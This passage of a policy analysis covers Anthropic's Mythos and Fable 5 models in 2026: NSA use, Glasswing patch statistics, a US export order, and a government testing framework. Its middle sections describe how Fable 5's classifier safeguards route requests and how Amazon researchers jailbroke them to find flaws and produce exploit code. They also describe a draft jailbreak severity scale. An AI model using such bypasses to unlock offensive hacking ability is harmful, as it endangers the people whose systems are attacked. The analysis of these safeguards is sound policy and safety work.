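The National Security Agency (NSA), which both gathers intelligence and attacks foreign networks, is a more awkward case. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of US and British coverage, recounts an April Axios report that the NSA was using Mythos despite a federal ban on Anthropic's technology. The ban followed the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, in a dispute over using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.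 In June the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to help the agency use the model.

It is less clear what the agency used the model for. Ferreira (2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*) relayed a claim that it was used for offensive cyber operations, but Сизов found it uncertain whether the model or the engineers had any part in live hacking. If they did, describing the programme as purely defensive left out one of its most important users. Later in June, parts of the agency lost access to the successor model, Mythos 5, when the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

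A government in this position has mixed motives, because a lead of the kind Danzig described is useful for both defence and attack. An agency that defends government networks wants a newly found flaw repaired everywhere at once, while one that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to keep it secret. Both would be advising the president on who else should get the model.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

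A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 such findings in open-source software. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. But only 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had been patched. Some of the reports were recent, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

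Six months later the gap was wider. Poireault (2026) reported a harsh review by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that tracks software vulnerabilities, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity went through the public ledger where Anthropic lists some of its open-source findings.

| Open-source findings, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings, most of them unchecked | 37,966 |
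| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those listed: reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of those listed: marked fixed | 217 |
| Of those listed: not yet reported | 193 |
| Of those listed: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Of those listed: withdrawn | 419 |

On these numbers, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that since early September the total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000 and the number marked fixed had grown by 15. Garrity called this "a staggering failure".

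Anthropic's own dashboard shows a higher figure for the same day, with 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). *Glasswing*, a German comparison of the two counts, explains the difference (Cornelißen, 2026). Anthropic counts every flaw for which a maintainer has published a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report, while VulnCheck counts only entries that the ledger labels as fixed. Anthropic's count was 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By this count, maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in two months, compared with 15 by VulnCheck's. VulnCheck's suggestion that repairs had nearly stopped therefore looks wrong, but the great majority of reported flaws were still open on either count.

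Both counts also leave out what the partners repaired in their own products. Anthropic says Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than are marked as fixed in the entire ledger. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. These are the programme's best results, but outsiders can do little to check them, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their software without announcing who or what found the problem.

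Garrity's doubts about quality are better founded. Among the findings in the September ledger that both the model and maintainers had rated, the model called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers agreed that 51.3% were. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports, examined 34 of them, and judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real, but Cornelißen points out that this rate applies only to the 6,376 of 37,966 findings that outside firms had checked, and that it counts duplicates as valid.

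People were the bottleneck throughout. In October Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The new service let maintainers request scans and judge the findings themselves, and Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for all findings. This got reports out faster but left volunteers to sort them. The model could find flaws better than all but the most skilled people, but it rated their severity poorly, and maintainers needed accurate ratings to know what to fix first.

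VulnCheck also tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because the number would be low whether the flaws were trivial or defenders had fixed the serious ones first. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen thinks this explains the review's sharp tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

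### Who gets protected, and for how long

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, decided whose software got early protection. Its named partners were nearly all large American businesses, so early protection for a regional hospital or a foreign water company depended on whether one of them supplied its software. The programme's defenders can fairly answer that one often does, and that a repaired flaw in Linux or Firefox protects everyone who installs the update. The June expansion and the October tiers also opened the programme to many more applicants.

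That answer works less well for software that only one organisation uses, and it leaves the choice of partners with Anthropic. In April, the company suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be ideal for such work in the medium term. Until one exists, a government can object to the choice of partners but has no regular way to change it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, questioned the motive, criticising restricted releases of this kind as "fear-based marketing". The UK results partly answer him, since a government body with no product to sell also found a large jump in ability. But they support him in another respect. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance* reports that the institute thought the jump was probably a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding,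 which other companies were also making, rather than a breakthrough peculiar to one model.

Other developers caught up quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's model had reached a similar level and become the second to complete The Last Ones. The open-weight GLM 5.3 has since built working Firefox exploits on its own. Holding back its model let Anthropic delay only its own contribution to the danger, and Anthropic predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable.

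It replied that even a short lead helps if defenders use it well. The evidence for this is good when the company that finds the flaws also owns the code. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to their fixing their own software. But if companies can fix that many flaws with a publicly available model, some of Glasswing's benefit didn't depend on restricting Mythos Preview.

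The lead was too short for open-source software. Maintainers still hadn't fixed thousands of reported flaws by the time other models could find them, and Anthropic held an unpublished list of tens of thousands more possible flaws, which would be extremely useful to anyone who stole it. A longer delay would have helped only if maintainers had also had more people to check reports and write patches, and $4 million in donations could not pay for many.

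## The June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products so that it could sell a model of this class to the public while keeping its hacking ability from most customers. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, came with filters that blocked dangerous cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department restricted both products under export law, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the restriction as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

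### From launch to return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company now needed a licence to provide either model abroad or to a "foreign person" anywhere, meaning anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

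Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm whose client sued over the order. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 US companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He also cleared the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list at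 any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

The product with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than filters. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

In the meantime, cybersecurity defenders lost a tool. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that the order, which was meant to stop cyberattacks, had hurt those defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Semafor reported that European officials and other US allies were frustrated at how much they now depended on Washington.

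### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests to the model and its answers. If a classifier detects dangerous cybersecurity work, it blocks Fable 5 from responding. Since Anthropic's changes in June, the user gets a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests much as it did for Mythos Preview, but it now separates searches for software flaws by whether other widely available models could find them. Finding flaws those models can't counts as high-risk dual use, as does developing exploits. The earlier classifiers only flagged prohibited and high-risk work by vetted partners. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block such work, because Anthropic can't tell security testers from criminals among the general public.

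Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models could also find. Anthropic would like to allow most of it but blocks a large share as a safety margin. Benign work, such as debugging or installing patches, should get through. A wide margin reduces the chance that a harmful request gets through, but it also makes the model refuse some harmless ones. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin wider than in any earlier launch, and many users complained.

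Anthropic also trained the model to decline dangerous requests, monitored use for patterns of misuse, and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic warned at launch that people would find narrower jailbreaks, and it expected someone to find a universal one eventually.

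One of Fable 5's safeguards concerned architectural insight. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes limits on the model's help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic at first planned to hide these limits, so that users wouldn't know when a weaker model had taken over, but dropped that plan after protests. It said the limits were meant to avoid speeding up AI development. Critics suspected that it wanted to avoid helping competitors, and the limits would serve both purposes.

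### What Amazon's researchers showed

Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and is a Glasswing partner. Its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws despite the filters. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The research reached the government, and the two sides then gave very different accounts of how serious the findings were.

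David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said the jailbreak gave access to something with the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when it refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few simple, already known flaws.

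Anthropic later tested that claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight of the other models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had reached only the safety margin, where the filters block work that is probably harmless.

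This is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the bypass technique could do. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both find easy flaws, so those flaws can't show whether the technique unlocked the ability that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. Testers would have had to try the technique on flaws that only a model of that class could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its account doesn't describe a test of that kind.

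The Center for AI Safety objected that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5, the version without the strict safeguards, too risky for general release. If users could easily get round Fable 5's safeguards, the public would have roughly the model that Anthropic had decided it shouldn't have. The objection depends on how easily users could do this, and testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours is some evidence against it. Still, Anthropic can't expect officials to treat a flaw in the safeguards as trivial until it has shown what the flaw lets users do, because it considers the model too dangerous to sell without them.

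The government never published its evidence. At a congressional hearing reported by S&P Global (2026) in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, the department's centre for evaluating AI models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Perhaps CAISI tested the old ones only after the order, or officials were worried about something besides the safeguards.

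Semafor reported that officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to the model, though Anthropic says the government never raised this. A better filter would not stop a partner from sharing its access, but a list of approved users might. The clearance of 26 June looks like a response to that concern, and the new filter four days later looks like a response to Amazon's report.

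Hoefer, who works in government relations, says a state could control a model based on how much it adds to what an adversary can already do, or based only on whether it has a sensitive ability. The argument for the first approach is that restricting an ability available elsewhere costs American companies a lot while denying an adversary very little. The argument for the second is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so a state that waits for proof that the ability is new may act too late. The second approach is also much easier for officials, who needn't track what every other model can do.

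The public evidence does not support the order well, whether the ground was the jailbreak or the ability to find flaws. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. If the ability to find flaws was enough to justify the order, GPT-5.5 should have faced the same one, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

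Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restrictions. But two weeks later OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about what the models could do and not only about Anthropic.

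### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce regulates exports of civilian goods, software and technology that may have military uses. It gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out its detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. It usually controls an item by adding it to a public list. In urgent cases, it can instead send an "is informed" letter to privately notify one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

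Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Nobody had previously used one to cut off all foreigners everywhere. Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve a letter that creates the need for a licence.

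Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which carries a Reuters report, says this was the danger he named in the letter. He also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

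Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the order required a licence for every foreign person in the world, including a Canadian accountant who used Fable 5 for spreadsheets. The rule behind the order applies to named countries, and the firm found no precedent for using it this broadly.

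To cover foreigners inside the US, the order relied on the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil counts as an export to that person's country. For example, an American engineer who hands secret chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California is treated as having exported them to China. Whether the rule applies to Fable 5 therefore depends on whether a user who types in a question and reads the reply has received a "release" of technology.

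Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things Commerce might have been controlling: the model's weights, its answers, and access to it. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The weights fit the law best, but they stay on servers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud providers, so ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

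Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues in detail that access isn't a release. When Commerce revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item doesn't necessarily count as a release, and that potential access doesn't count if it reveals nothing of the underlying technology. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone using Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights, source code or design.

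Commerce's earlier opinions support this reading. Mayer Brown points to three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on to conclude that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. They were still on Commerce's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Congress would hardly need to add that power if Commerce already had it, though a supporter could reply that the bill only removes doubt.

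The government's best argument is that a user can partly copy a model from its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting abilities from its models this way. Commerce could argue that if enough answers transfer a model's abilities abroad, providing those answers amounts to releasing the technology.

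The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that a chatbot's answers shouldn't count as a release merely because someone might distil a model from them. It compares the answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, which is translated from the source code programmers write. An engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports.

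The comparison is persuasive as law, but it understates the practical danger, because a distilled model can be useful without being an exact copy. Still, the distillation argument fits this case poorly, because it would apply to every capable model that foreigners can use, whether or not anyone had found a jailbreak. A filter against one jailbreak would also do very little to stop a laboratory from collecting ordinary answers, so the new filter was a strange reason to lift the order if its purpose was to prevent distillation.

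Rozenshtein also considers a narrower theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item, so a particular answer, such as instructions for a controlled hacking tool, might itself be technology. This theory avoids the problem about release because the user receives the answer. It is also attractive for a system with uneven capabilities, since it would cover dangerous answers about hacking but not help with essays. But Lutnick didn't identify any controlled items or particular answers. He restricted the models as a whole, and hundreds of millions of people lost a general-purpose tool because of a dispute about one of its abilities.

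The government had few better legal options. The Biden administration had created a control on model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a temporary category on its control list, with published technical thresholds. Developers could then at least find out before a launch whether their model was likely to need a licence.

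No court decided whether the order was valid. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane.

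Companies therefore still face the threat of another letter. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

### The terms of return

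To make Fable 5 available again, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how well it would block other techniques. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, some of the model's most valuable work. Anthropic intends to reduce these false alarms and has already done similar work on a separate filter. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier to allow more harmless biology requests.

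Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with the tests. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide computing power for their research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

These commitments are useful because they let officials test a model before hundreds of millions of people depend on it. But they are Anthropic's own published terms. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" without elaborating. Frenkel and Swanson of *The New York Times*, who saw the letter of 30 June, quote only a general statement that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks.

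The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticizes this private settlement for leaving no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. Other developers can't learn from it how strong their safeguards need to be. The center also warns that companies may disclose fewer weaknesses if disclosure leads to a recall. Researchers who find a modest flaw in a partner's model will also have reason to be careful about whom they tell.

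The order produced results quickly. Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but within 18 days it had built a new filter and offered officials more access. A less drastic order might have been enough. Officials could, for instance, have told Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until the new filter was ready. Some requests would have slipped through, but users could have continued working on spreadsheets and translations as usual.

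### A scale for jailbreaks

The word "jailbreak" can mean anything from a trivial bypass to complete access, which was part of the trouble in June. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, have since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

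- Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

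According to Anthropic's test results, weaker models could do everything in the report, so Amazon's jailbreak stops at that first step. The other criteria would have made it look more serious. It worked on several flaws, so it has some breadth. Anthropic describes it as little more than an ordinary request, so using it would take hardly any skill. Amazon's researchers kept the technique among trusted parties, which supports a low discoverability score, but the draft gives the highest score to any technique so easy to find that it might as well be public.

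So the rating depends almost entirely on capability gain and how assessors measure it. The gain is zero if they judge by the flaws in Amazon's report, but it might be higher if they consider what the same technique could have found in harder code. With a simple technique, the total could then rise quickly. Sacks, by describing a cyber weapon, in effect claimed that the gain was large. Using the scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but both sides would have known which test to run.

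It also includes Hoefer's idea of added risk, which was the position Anthropic took in June. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been severe. Today a jailbreak that produced the same finding would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

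That is reasonable for a flaw that most organisations have repaired, but less reassuring for a general ability. If several models learn to break into poorly defended hospitals, a jailbreak that unlocks this ability in one more model adds little and so gets a lower score, even though the hospitals are in more danger than before. A government that relied on the scale would also need to measure the total risk.

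### Removing the skill in training

Anthropic's filters work only while Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without filters or monitoring, and no order can recall the copies. The Chinese company Moonshot, which intended to publish the weights of its new Kimi K3.1 Pro, tried to weaken the model's skill at cyberattacks by leaving material about them out of the training data.

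Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points of improvement, or more than four-fifths. The drop in score means the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That might matter in an attack with many steps, but it would matter much less if the attacker could retry failed steps.

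The small effect has two likely explanations. Moonshot may have missed some of the relevant material, in which case more thorough filtering would help. Or the model may have learned much of its hacking from ordinary code, in which case a developer could remove the skill only by making the model a worse programmer, which few developers would accept. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

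Filtering training data also affects every user alike. Anthropic could reserve Mythos 5 for vetted defenders and sell Fable 5 to the public because both products run on one model that still has the skill. Moonshot's decision to filter left a hospital's security team with the same weakened tool as a criminal. But users can't talk a model into revealing what it never learned, so this protection doesn't depend on stopping every jailbreak. Someone with enough data and computing power could still train part of the skill back in.

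AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the decision in the context of growing fears that more autonomous AI could speed up hacking. Moonshot still published the weights on 4 November. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores, and put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind as of 3 December.

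Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for hacking, of six to seven months. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, had even more uneven abilities. When Moonshot announced it in mid-July, two weeks after Fable 5's return, it scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that a British test found it far behind the leading models in cybersecurity.

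In July, American export controls still had a lead to protect, in the same ability that worried officials. But K3.1 Pro came out only three months later and scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on the hacking test, even though Moonshot had tried to hold it back. An American licence requirement for Fable 5 does not slow a Chinese company that trains its own model, unless the company was relying on Fable 5's answers to train it.

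Open-weight models also affect how long Fable 5's filters make sense. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws only when other widely available models couldn't find them, although it blocks exploit-writing regardless. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly Mythos 5's skill around the turn of the year. By its own rules, Anthropic should then let Fable 5's users look for most of the flaws it kept them from finding in June.

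## The US testing programme of 2026 and what a test can show

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a plan to examine such models before their release. For the next six months, officials disagreed about who should do the testing and how much to reveal about it. Even a well-run programme would have been limited, because a test can prove that a model has an ability but can hardly ever prove that it lacks one.

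### What the order provides

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified set of tests for AI models' advanced hacking abilities. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework through which developers could show such models to the government.

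A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Government access therefore comes before even a limited release like Project Glasswing.

The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) lead the work. The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which already tested frontier models. It only requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce secretary, through the head of CAISI's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

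The section on testing does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. That limit applies only to that section, so a developer deciding whether to volunteer still had to consider the Commerce Department's powers under export law.

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Project Glasswing had shown the need for one, since maintainers received far more reports than they could handle. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the next fiscal year.

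The same analysis warns that the voluntary scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short. The criteria are a particular problem for systems with uneven capabilities, because the order defines coverage by hacking ability alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a virus, or could design a much better successor, would not be covered. Thirty days is also short for a review, given that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated industrial attack only weeks after the first version failed it.

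### CAISI and the NSA

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. A few days later CAISI deleted its notice at the White House's request. According to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*, which was based partly on unnamed sources, the White House said the notice would conflict with the coming executive order.

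In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed the news, which came from people familiar with the matter. Accounts differ on how far the restriction went. Gizmodo, summarising the original Wall Street Journal story, wrote that CAISI would probably keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, but Gold's sources said it could not even meet with them. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

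Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, which asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. He praised the NSA's expertise but wanted the two agencies to work together. His best example was CAISI's published work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That work had helped American businesses decide what not to install, which a classified report could not have done.

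Officials who wanted CAISI to do the testing told Gold that no other agency had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Others preferred the NSA. CAISI was small, with about 30 people and less than $15 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the centre hired a director who left within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

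CAISI could do little to defend its role, because its duties, which include managing the agreements with companies and testing foreign models, are not written into law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes this gap and says that more money alone might not give CAISI the authority to carry out those duties. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November it still wasn't publishing. Some critics feared that the White House might soften its findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it money and influence.

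The NSA meanwhile wanted more access. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He didn't say which companies had agreed or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. According to the report, "access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government computers, or having a model to test the security of classified networks. What a tester can learn depends heavily on the type of access. Through a company's service, the NSA can see how the model answers under the company's settings. With its own copy, it could also change the prompts and tools freely, run the model for as long as it liked, and train it further.

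The NSA probably knows better than any other agency what a capable attacker does, which would help it write realistic tests. But it is also a customer. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and the NSA was already trying out Mythos on American military networks and testing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The mixed motives the NSA had over Mythos Preview could therefore affect a 30-day review too.

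### A finished framework that stayed secret

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It also would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber ability, so the framework seems to have kept the order's narrow scope.

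*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the one rule that became public after officials met the big AI companies on 4 August: open-weight models would be exempt. The exemption makes some sense for models that are already out, since the NSA can download them like anyone else, but much less for unreleased ones, because nobody can recall the weights if a later test goes badly. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers were unlikely to volunteer for NSA testing anyway, but the exemption also covers American developers who might have.

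The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the unpublished documents, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right also called for publication, and argues that the secrecy favours large companies because they saw the rules in advance while open-source developers were mostly left out. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still had not published the framework. The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

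Gold's sources described a lot of confusion even inside the companies, including about which types of models the government would review.

### How a capability test works

A capability test, classified or not, begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, with what help and to whom. If testers worry that a criminal gang with ordinary computer skills could use a new model to shut down a regional water company, they know how much skill to assume in the user and what would count as success. Governments can think of threats that companies can't easily test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only a government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

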